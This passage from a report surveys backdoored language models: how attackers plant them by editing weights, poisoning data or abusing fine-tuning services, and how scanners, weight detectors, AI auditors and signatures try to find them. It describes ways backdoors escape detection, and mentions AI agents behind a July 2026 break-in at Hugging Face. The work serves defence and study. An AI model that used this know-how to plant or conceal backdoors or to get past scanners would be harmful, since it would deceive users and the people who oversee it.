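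The original attempt happened without such help, and Cohere later published its records. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who studied the records accepted that the model invents suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. Nobody has identified a trigger. Before Cohere's report, *The model you downloaded*, from the newsletter siliconsandstudio, stated that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, and this case does not change that.

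### Why an absence of known cases is weak evidence

PoisonGPT put an edited model on a public hub under a misleading name, and the fake OpenAI page reached the top of that hub's trending list. These cases show that deceptive uploads can succeed, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar uploads failed or how many visitors noticed something wrong. The demonstrators also chose their own models, so their results can't show what share of models the attack would work on.

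The lack of confirmed victims is hard to interpret because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Even then, the victim may blame a programming mistake or a malicious web page that the agent had read. Suppose that each backdoored model in public use has a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the others. The probability that nobody has discovered any of n such models is

0.95ⁿ

If each backdoored model independently had a 5% chance of being discovered, the probability that all of them escaped notice would be 60% for ten models, so having no known cases would be unsurprising. For 50 models it would be 8%. If the chance of discovery were 50%, ten models would all escape notice only about once in a thousand times. The lack of known cases is therefore much stronger evidence against a large number of backdoored models than against a few, and its strength depends on a discovery rate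 that nobody has measured.

Scanning a whole hub would not yet give a reliable count of backdoored models. Work on scanners is recent, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its results as groundwork for a practical scanner. A detector that Zeng and colleagues obtained from an AI agent caught 91.4% of models edited with their own method, but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If a hub held a million models and 400 of them had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 366 of those along with nearly 97,000 clean models. Fewer than one in 250 of the flagged models would have a backdoor, and investigators would need another way to identify them.

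## Whether planted behaviour leaves the same traces in different models

Detectors offer an indirect way to compare backdoors. If one detector recognises altered models from several families, those models must share a trace that clean models lack. But that trace may come from how researchers planted the behaviour rather than from the models themselves. Microsoft investigated whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones and whether a scanner can extract their triggers with few false alarms.

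### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on three signals. It needs a model's files, but not a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

One trace is a change in how the model processes text that contains the trigger. Attention weights measure how strongly the computation at one token draws on another. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them. The output also had lower entropy, meaning it was less varied. For example, four equally likely next tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If the trigger raises the probability of one to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

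Another signal is leakage. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and they often write one out, including the trigger, when given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message.

Approximate triggers can also activate the planted behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with fragments. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

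The scanner first collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings and looks for fragments that recur. It cuts these into candidate triggers and gives each candidate x the score

L(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

where

- A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate;
- H is the entropy of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself;
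- D is the log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer the model would otherwise have given;
- γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

A real trigger should make all three parts low. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any candidate changes the model's behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of them repeat a fixed sentence and the other six write insecure code. The last column shows how often the leaked outputs contained the trigger.

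| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected | Leaked outputs with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | fixed sentence | 5 of 6 | 72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | fixed sentence | 4 of 6 | 80 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed sentence | 12 of 12 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fixed sentence | 10 of 12 | 68 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fixed sentence | 3 of 3 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | fixed sentence | 1 of 1 | – |
| OpenHermes-13B | fixed sentence | 1 of 1 | – |
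| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 of 3 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | insecure code | 2 of 3 | 51 |

The detection rate was 88% for the fixed sentence and 83% for insecure code. The Qwen-based models leaked the trigger more often than Phi-4-mini, but this did not make them easier to detect. The scanner missed two of the six Qwen-based models because it ranked pieces of the planted sentence above the trigger. The gap in detection between the Qwen-based models and Phi-4-mini may be due to chance, since two failures distributed at random among the 18 models would both fall on Qwen-based ones about one time in ten.

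The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one candidate for Llama-2-13B-chat came close to the threshold. Because the sample is small, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

These results show that the signals occur in models from several developers. They are weaker evidence that backdoors in general produce these signals, because all 41 models in the larger test had learned the same trigger and the same sentence. Half of the training examples also contained the trigger, which probably encouraged memorisation. The search requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the last step used a different test for each of the two behaviours, so a scan with only these tests could miss a third kind.

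All 47 backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than direct weight edits. Editing weights with a formula such as BadEdit's never trains the model to reproduce whole examples, so the edited model may have nothing to leak. The scanner's later steps cannot find a trigger that is not among the leaked fragments. Severi and Bullwinkel also worked on Lazarus, so running the scanner on the edited models from that work would be an obvious next test.

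### The same signals in other experiments

Other researchers have found some of these signals in different backdoors. *ConfGuard* (2025) tested five kinds of attack on three language models and found that triggered models wrote the attacker's text with unusually high and steady confidence, which agrees with the drop in entropy. This finding probably applies best to backdoors with fixed outputs. The Hacker News likewise reports that Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors with deterministic output.

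In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also made the backdoored models give harmful answers, which supports the signal from approximate triggers.

The edited models from Tsinghua are a counterexample. Liu and colleagues report that these models called positive reviews negative in 98.4% of cases with the exact trigger, and in at most 9.4% with each of five similar or trigger-free inputs. So an attacker who has feedback can largely remove this signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training might do the same.

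One outside check also found no leakage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. The check used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it is not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. The trigger was also an obsessive style of writing about the subject, which a model can learn without memorising any particular string.

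Models may be more alike in how they process a trigger than in where they process it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler features. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal forward, and others tracked the new language. Turning off some of the features that carried the signal suppressed the behaviour, but a feature could detect the trigger almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour.

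According to the study, this division of roles should hold for other backdoors even if their layers and outputs differ. If so, a detector that looks for these roles could work on more models than one that looks in a fixed place. But the evidence comes from one harmless task.

### Traces of a Lazarus edit

Zeng and colleagues looked for traces in the weights. Lazarus works only if a few neurons push the output strongly towards chosen tokens, so those neurons' weights must be above a minimum size.

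In a gated layer, each neuron has two incoming lists of weights, g and w, and one outgoing list, d. For an input vector u, the length of what the neuron adds to the output is at most

‖g‖ ‖w‖ ‖d‖ ‖u‖²

If a one-token command needs a push of length c, and one neuron supplies it, then the product ‖g‖ ‖w‖ ‖d‖ must be at least c/‖u‖². This bound follows from how the layer works, so it holds in any model that uses the same kind of layer and adds its output directly. But whether the edited neuron stands out depends on how large the same product is for ordinary neurons. An attacker can also lower the minimum for each neuron by spreading the push over more of them.

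The team's detector uses five measurements of this kind and needs no clean copy of the model. Two came from studying how a language model had identified edited files, and three from the way Lazarus constructs its edits. The team had 114 edited and 103 clean model files, and trained the detector on 151 of them and tested it on the other 66.

| Measurements used | Edited files flagged | Clean files flagged |
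|---|---|---|
| Two suggested by AI analysis | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Three based on the Lazarus method | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

The measurements based on the Lazarus method keep the false positive rate down. They test for features such as an outgoing list that points towards a single token, which other editing methods don't necessarily produce. The detector may therefore do much worse on a BadEdit model, and Zeng and colleagues say it still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

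The 114 edited files are also less varied than one would expect from so many. They come from three base models, Nemotron, Qwen and Gemma, with 38 files each. For each base model and type of trigger, the team made 19 versions, 18 of which differ only in their training settings, so the files form six groups of closely related edits. The team split the files at random, so the detector had almost certainly been trained on near-copies of most of the edited files in the test.

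Every edited file in the split comes from one of the three base models, whereas most of the clean files come from other models. If the three base models had unusual weights before editing, the detector could score well partly by recognising them. Training it on edits of two base models and testing it on edits of the third would show how much it depends on familiar models.

### Audits by language models

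Zeng and colleagues also gave each of the 217 files to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no reference copy or information about the attack.

| Auditor | File | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 |
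| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus but never judged a file clean. Opus almost always reached a decision and was right about most of the clean files. But it also judged 41% of the edited files clean, so that verdict is weak evidence that a file is unedited.

In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor of a clean Nemotron model mistook a normal pattern of activity for an edit. Language models often direct surplus attention to a token that carries little information, which produces unusually strong activity at that token. The auditor of the edited version found all seven altered neurons, but one of them happened to appear in the example in its instructions.

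### When altered models are rare

The earlier example of a hub with a million models showed how false alarms can outnumber true ones when backdoors are rare. If a share π of models have a backdoor, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the clean ones, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on a hub contain a Lazarus edit. The measured rates would give these results:

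| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based detector | 9 | 969 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 194 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 97 | 7.0% |

Astra does best here because it flagged only one clean file in the experiment. Its rate is uncertain, since one more mistake would have doubled it. The detector's rate is just as uncertain. Three false alarms among 31 clean files are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 26%, which would mean 200 to 2,600 false alarms on this hub.

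The detector would need a false positive rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was that low, the team would have to test more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

Investigators could narrow their search by examining only the models that both the detector and Astra flag. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, that would leave 16 files to examine by hand, about 7 of them altered and 9 clean. Their mistakes are probably not independent, though, because a clean model with strange weights could mislead both.

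Microsoft's scanner has an advantage at this stage because it produces a candidate trigger when it flags a model. An investigator can enter the candidate trigger and see how the model responds, which is much quicker than working out why a neuron has large weights.

### Why benchmarks and perplexity miss small edits

A hub could instead run standard benchmarks on every upload and reject models whose scores had changed. That would catch clumsy edits, such as the JailbreakEdit version of Llama-3.1-8B that lost 15.8 points on MMLU. It would have missed most of the edits made at Tsinghua. Liu and colleagues found that, across the 18 edited models, the average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.43%.

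The main reason is that benchmark questions do not contain the trigger. Suppose one question in 100,000 happened to set off a backdoor. The seven tests have 6,026 questions in total, so the chance of even one triggered question would be about 6%, and one wrong answer would change the score by less than 0.02 points. Perplexity has the same weakness because it averages over a long text in which the trigger rarely or never occurs.

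Averages can also hide side effects that do occur without the trigger. On ordinary reviews from the collection not used for editing, the edited Llama models misjudged positive reviews 0.73 points more often than before and negative reviews 0.55 points less often. The collections contain equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy fell by only

(0.73 − 0.55) / 2 = 0.09 points

although the models had changed their answer on an average of 46.5 reviews. Liu's team recommends reporting errors separately for each class and including inputs that resemble possible triggers. This would expose careless edits, but the auditor still has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like.

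Simple statistics on the weights can also miss some edits. The Tsinghua edits that changed nearly all of one table sometimes changed it by as little as 0.29% of its overall size. The edit that changed 6,144 weights left more than a billion others unchanged. A check for large changes could miss the first kind of edit, and a check for widespread changes would miss the second.

### What a trusted original adds

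All of this is easier if the auditor has a clean copy of the same model. Subtracting the clean weights from the suspect ones removes oddities that were already in the original and leaves only what somebody changed. For the seven-neuron Lazarus edit of Nemotron, the difference would be 21 lists of numbers, with zeros everywhere else.

A ROME-type edit also leaves a recognisable pattern. With a single key, the update formula multiplies one column of numbers by one row, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same row, which means the change is a matrix of rank one. An edit with several keys has a rank no higher than the number of keys, while ordinary full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could produce a rank in the thousands. The pattern follows from the formula, so it is the same in every model family, even though the numbers differ. The changes made by a LoRA adapter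 also have low rank, so the pattern does not prove tampering.

The comparison is most useful when someone claims to have changed nothing, but most uploads are fine-tuned or compressed versions, which are supposed to differ from the original. For these, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking for a few lists of weights that changed a lot among many that changed slightly. This method suits Lazarus better than the Tsinghua edits that spread a small change over a whole table. Fine-tuning a model after editing it would also add widespread changes that could hide the edit.

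*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested whether backdoors stand out among the changes made by fine-tuning. Its method scores a model by comparing its weight change with those of clean fine-tuned models. The threshold is the highest score from a separate group of clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model in the study. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, the model used for development, 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2, and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen.

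The method also worked on two other model families, but with a smaller margin, and the Qwen threshold came from a single clean model. In one test, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with smaller steps. Adjusting for the size of the weight change removed both false alarms.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model usually have no original weights to compare it with. This seems too pessimistic for versions of well-known open-weight models, if the uploader names the right base. It is true of a new model released by its own developer, because no earlier copy exists. Signing model files can show which copy is the original, but not whether the original is safe.

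### Unfamiliar models and attackers who adapt

Detectors often do worse on models that other researchers have poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own models, and each found fewer backdoors than its original paper had led the team to expect. One of them, ICLScan, detected 67% of the poisoned Gemma models, 42% of the Llama models, a third of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the Qwen-based ones. It needed to be given the planted behaviour in advance to find any. The team has a rival method, but differences this large suggest that a detector's success on one model family is a poor guide to its success on another.

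*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers the widest range of architectures, with 18 models from 14 families, including some that are not transformers. Its detection test included only five backdoored files, which can represent at most five of those families. The scanner classified four of the five as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files, so like Astra it could not confirm that a model was clean. The researchers had also used all 22 files while developing the scanner.

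Searching for the trigger directly is also difficult because many models can misbehave without a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of trigger recovery, assumes that the defender knows what behaviour the attacker wants. Three methods that used gradients to search for a prompt never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, strings that make the model comply with harmful requests for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Ranking candidate strings by how often they produced the behaviour recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this method only works if the trigger is among the candidates.

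Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger, such as a particular year, but succeeded only with simple artificial backdoors.

A few studies have tested backdoors designed to avoid detection. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes one in its benchmark and finds that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals what the backdoor is. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model act as if certain text were invisible. A classifier trained on the model's final internal vectors recovered the hidden content from two simpler versions of the backdoor, with scores of 0.79 and 0.57. The classifier failed against a hardened version in every model family the researchers trained.

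The same study shows why a detector needs a reference for each model. One of its measurements compares how information moves through a suspect model with the normal range across model families. In Gemma-4-31B, even an attack that nobody had tried to conceal fell within that range.

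## Open-weight and API-only systems compared

Most detectors described so far need a model's files. A company that uses a model through an API doesn't have those files, so it can't scan the weights for a backdoor, but its staff can't plant one there either. Whether this makes an API-only model safer than an open-weight one depends on who can change, check and repair the weights.

### Tampering and misuse

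Much of the public debate about open weights concerns users who deliberately remove a model's safety constraints. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how users can do this and run the model on their own hardware, where a company has little insight into what they do. A backdoor, by contrast, harms users who don't know the model has been changed.

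A defence against tampering may not prevent misuse, and the reverse is also true. Checking a file's hash helps users confirm that they have the original model, but it doesn't hinder anyone who wants to alter it. Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News, it could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. This kind of monitoring is an advantage of API-only models, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the weights.

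Both sides of the debate over open and closed models can cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but it is not evidence about backdoors, because nothing suggests that anyone had altered the weights of the AI agents responsible. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, points out that the agents ran on a closed model. CBS News adds that the safeguards of closed models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation, so the company used open-weight models instead.

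Both problems can arise when a stranger publishes a model with its safety constraints removed. People download it because they want that change, but the stranger may also have planted behaviour they didn't ask for.

### Six routes

The table lists the main ways in which an attacker could gain control of a model's weights or behaviour.

| Route | Systems it reaches | Access it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
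| Editing a downloaded file | open-weight | a copy of the weights, and a way to get the edited copy into use | many laboratory experiments |
| Republishing an altered copy | open-weight | an account on a hub, and users who choose the copy | PoisonGPT; fake model pages that spread ordinary malware |
| Poisoning training data | both | a way to get text into a developer's training set | controlled training runs |
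| Customer fine-tuning service | API-only, normally one customer's version | a customer account, or influence over a customer's examples | a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Tampering by an insider | both | permission to change weights or training data | a recognised threat, with no confirmed case of planted behaviour |
| Theft or intrusion at the provider | mainly API-only | reading the weights to steal them, or writing to them to plant behaviour | a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models; no confirmed case of planted behaviour |

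The first two routes exist because the weights are public, and they have by far the most experimental evidence. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed BadEngram, the attack on memory tables. Help Net Security reports that in one experiment the attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. The two companies note that the original developer cannot control every copy or later modification.

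An attacker can poison an API-only model's training data without using the API. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes attackers who put malicious content on web pages that developers will later collect. Souly's team found that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. Zeng and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hu and co-authors (2026) in which command-execution backdoors planted through early training data survived later training on clean data.

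Poisoning training data is the most plausible way for a complete outsider to alter an API-only model for all its users, but it gives the attacker limited control. The attacker can't tell which poisoned pages the developer collected or whether a filter removed them, and has to wait for the finished model to test the trigger.

### Why an outsider cannot edit an API-only model

An ordinary API takes text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. It doesn't return the weight matrix and input vectors required for the least-squares edits described earlier, or the information about dormant neurons required for Lazarus.

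For an attacker with only API access, not knowing the weights is a smaller obstacle than being unable to change them. Even with a perfect copy, the attacker would have to overwrite the file from which the provider's servers load the model, and an interface for sending prompts has no command for that. Researchers who experiment with weight editing, such as Wang and colleagues, therefore assume that the attacker can write to the weights.

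The difference between reading a model's weights and changing them also matters for break-ins. An intruder who copies an API-only model can edit the copy and offer it to others, much like someone who republishes an altered open-weight model, but the provider's customers would still be using the original. To reach them, the intruder would have to change the file the provider serves, which may be protected quite differently from the place where the copy was stolen.

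If a model's weights were stolen, nobody could recall the copies, which is also a major drawback of open release. The theft would bring few of the benefits of open release, because researchers without permission to use the weights couldn't openly examine them.

### Fine-tuning services

Some providers let customers change a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the resulting version. Providers have a reason to keep this version separate from the one other customers use, since a model trained to write one firm's invoices would suit them poorly.

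Adapters offer a cheap way to do this. The provider keeps one table W for all customers and trains a separate adapter, BᵢAᵢ, for each customer i who wants a custom version. For an input x from that customer, the server computes

output = W x + BᵢAᵢ x

A customer without an adapter gets only the shared weights' output, W x. Training an adapter never changes W, so a backdoor in one customer's adapter doesn't affect the others. Other designs store a complete second copy of the weights, which also keeps the backdoor away from other customers. The separation would fail if a software error sent requests to the wrong version, or if the provider used one customer's examples to train the shared model.

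Souly's team planted their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They did not need to see the model's weights, because OpenAI changed the weights by training the model on the team's examples.

A backdoor in a customer's own copy of a model can affect many thousands of users. The customer may be the victim, since a contractor who prepares a company's training examples could add poisoned ones and so alter the chatbot for everyone who uses it. A dishonest company could also plant the backdoor itself and offer the model to the public through an app.

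OpenAI is closing fine-tuning to most customers. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. Since 2 July, it has also excluded organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, active customers will also be unable to create new training jobs. OpenAI's notice concerns the self-serve platform, so the company might still train custom models under other arrangements. OpenAI doesn't cite security as the reason in the notice.

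Versions that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, that date is 14 January 2027. A backdoor in one of these versions would normally stop working then, unless the customer trained another model on the same poisoned examples. Some customers who still want a custom model may turn to open-weight models, which are open to the file-based attack routes.

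### Insiders and intruders

Zeng and colleagues treat tampering by employees as the counterpart, for developers of proprietary models, of malicious uploads in open-weight communities. An employee who can write to the weights before deployment could use any of the editing methods described earlier, without needing a hub account or a misleading name. The edit would reach everyone who used the model.

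An employee of an open-weight developer could also plant a backdoor in a model before publication. The official release would then contain the backdoor while having the correct name and hash, so even users who avoided unofficial copies would get it. Outside researchers could scan the published file for backdoors, whereas only the provider and people it trusts could scan an API-only model.

The provider is well placed to detect a change made after training. It can keep the original file, record its hash and configure its servers to load only files that match. If the hashes differ, it can compare the suspect weights with the originals. But these checks don't help if an insider changed the weights before the provider recorded the hash, or poisoned the training data. Customers also can't confirm that a provider takes any of these precautions.

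### What a cryptographic signature proves

A hash shows whether two files are identical, and a signature also shows who vouches for a file. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, which only the developer should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash, since a given altered file has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching a 256-bit hash.

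CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes an integrity claim, that a named party vouches for a model with a particular hash, from a provenance claim, that the model came from a particular process. A basic signature on a file supports only the integrity claim. It can fail to protect users in several ways:

| What happened | Result of checking the signature |
|---|---|
| Somebody edited the file after the developer signed it | The check fails |
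| An employee edited the model before the developer signed it | The check succeeds |
| The developer trained the model on poisoned data | The check succeeds |
| A thief signed an altered file with the developer's stolen key | The check succeeds |
| A stranger signed an altered file under a similar name | The check succeeds, but for the stranger's identity |
| A volunteer made an honest compressed copy | The developer's signature doesn't fit the new file |

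A model's signature protects only users who know which name or key to expect. PoisonGPT's creators, for example, could have validly signed their model under the misspelled name "EleuterAI".

Legitimately compressing a model invalidates its original signature, just as malicious tampering would. CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* sets out three levels of signing. The first uses basic signatures, the second adds a chain of signatures that records the model's ancestry, and the third adds structured statements that software can check against an organisation's rules.

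With such a chain, the volunteer would sign the compressed file and state which original and which settings produced it. If the compression software gives the same output every time, anyone can repeat the compression and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to verify because a checker would need the training data, and small differences in hardware or software can change the result. Users would then have to trust the account given by whoever did the training.

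NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue so that customers can verify their origin and integrity, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). The company calls itself the first major model hub to do so.

### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance sorts risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. According to the guidance, as quoted by Help Net Security, "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", and the risk also depends on how an organisation uses the model and what safeguards surround it.

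On tampered models, the companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". An organisation should first use signatures to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

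Checking a model's hash before testing its behaviour makes sense for backdoors. A backdoored copy can give the same answers as the original on every test that lacks the trigger, but its hash differs, and comparing two hashes takes moments. Behaviour still needs testing afterwards, since a correctly signed model may write insecure code or lack safeguards.

The advice works best for official releases. An organisation that wants a specialised version made by a small developer may find no signature, or a valid one from someone it doesn't know, and then has to decide how much risk to accept. Zeng and colleagues recommend asking vendors which base model they used, what they changed and what audits they did, and warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety.

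Customers of an API-only model can't take the first step, because they send requests to a model name and have to trust that the provider's server has loaded the right file. They could repeat the same prompts every week and look for changes, but a change could also come from a legitimate software update.

In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of model assessment tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public index comparing open-weight and proprietary models now uses the two companies' risk categories. The index tests how models respond to harmful and legitimate requests. A good score may indicate how well the safeguards work, but by the companies' own argument, it can't show that nobody has altered the model.

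### How much inspection is worth

The best argument for open weights is that people other than the developer can find problems. In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter that made this argument. The version published by Microsoft says closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute also credits open models with greater transparency and wider adversarial testing, but warns that they pose unique risks.

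The letter's comparison of open weights to open-source software is only partly convincing. A programmer can often tell what a line of source code does by reading it, but a weight file contains billions of numbers, and existing detectors miss some backdoors and raise false alarms. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, note that developers of open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data or guarantee the integrity of the training process. Users can therefore compare a copy with the official release in detail and still know little about how the release came to behave as it does.

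Access to a model's weights is also of little use if nobody uses it to check the model. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation methods that account for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria that they proposed themselves. Only one family met all four, and most met none. This finding doesn't show that API-only models are better checked for backdoors.

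Access to a model's weights is still useful for finding backdoors. If researchers learn how to recognise a particular backdoor in the weights, anyone can check every public model for it the same day. With an API-only model, outsiders have to ask the provider to check and trust its answer.

### Repair and reach

API-only models have their clearest advantage after someone finds a backdoor, because the provider can replace the model file on its servers and every customer gets the repaired model without doing anything. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to retire one sooner if safety requires it.

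Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Shivam notes that the developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use either. A corrected release doesn't help people who never hear of it, and models that others have already built from the altered file may keep the backdoor. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation as saying that visible flaws in open models can also be fixed. This is true, but someone has to fix each copy separately.

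Central control of an API-only model speeds up repair, but if an attacker alters the model, every customer automatically receives the altered version. Someone who runs an open-weight model can keep using a file that has worked well for months, even if the developer's next release contains a backdoor or the developer withdraws the model.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to say which arrangement is riskier. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run open-weight models, and each has an independent 1% chance of downloading an altered copy. On average, ten organisations have a problem. The chance that all of them escape is

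0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same API-only model, and there is a 1% chance that somebody tampers with it. The average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody has a problem and a 1% chance that everybody does.

Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either one. Someone responsible for a banking system might prefer ten separate failures, while a single company has the same 1% risk either way. The real probabilities are unknown and may differ. Downloads aren't independent, because many people choose the same popular file, and a backdoor in an official release could reach nearly all of that model's users. API customers use different providers, so their risks are less closely linked than in the example.

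Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews. He has a strong case on misuse. With planted behaviour, more people can alter open weights, but the total risk also depends on how many victims each alteration reaches and how quickly someone can reverse it.

Organisations can use some protections with both open-weight and API-only models. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend input filters, output moderation, access limits and human oversight, partly because organisations can update these faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach, logging its commands and requiring approval for consequential ones. An API provider often supplies some of these protections, whereas someone who downloads only the weights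 has to supply them all.

### Between the two

Many services run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API. The weights are public, but customers can't see whether the service has loaded the official file, a compressed version or an altered copy from a stranger. They are exposed to file-based attacks but can't inspect the file. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that services show a model's provenance and audit status before customers use it, whether they download the model or reach it through an API.

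A newer arrangement puts closed weights on the customer's own servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE, under which the weights stay encrypted until the customer's system proves it meets the developer's conditions. The hardware produces a signed measurement of the running software, and a separate service checks this measurement before releasing the decryption key. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

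This would give a developer some of the control it loses by publishing weights, but customers still couldn't inspect the model freely. Because the check relies on signatures, it can't distinguish an authorised user from an attacker who has physically extracted a signing key from the hardware. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100, but its public test suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing those tests shows that the software follows the protocol, but a developer would still need to test the actual machine before trusting it with valuable weights.
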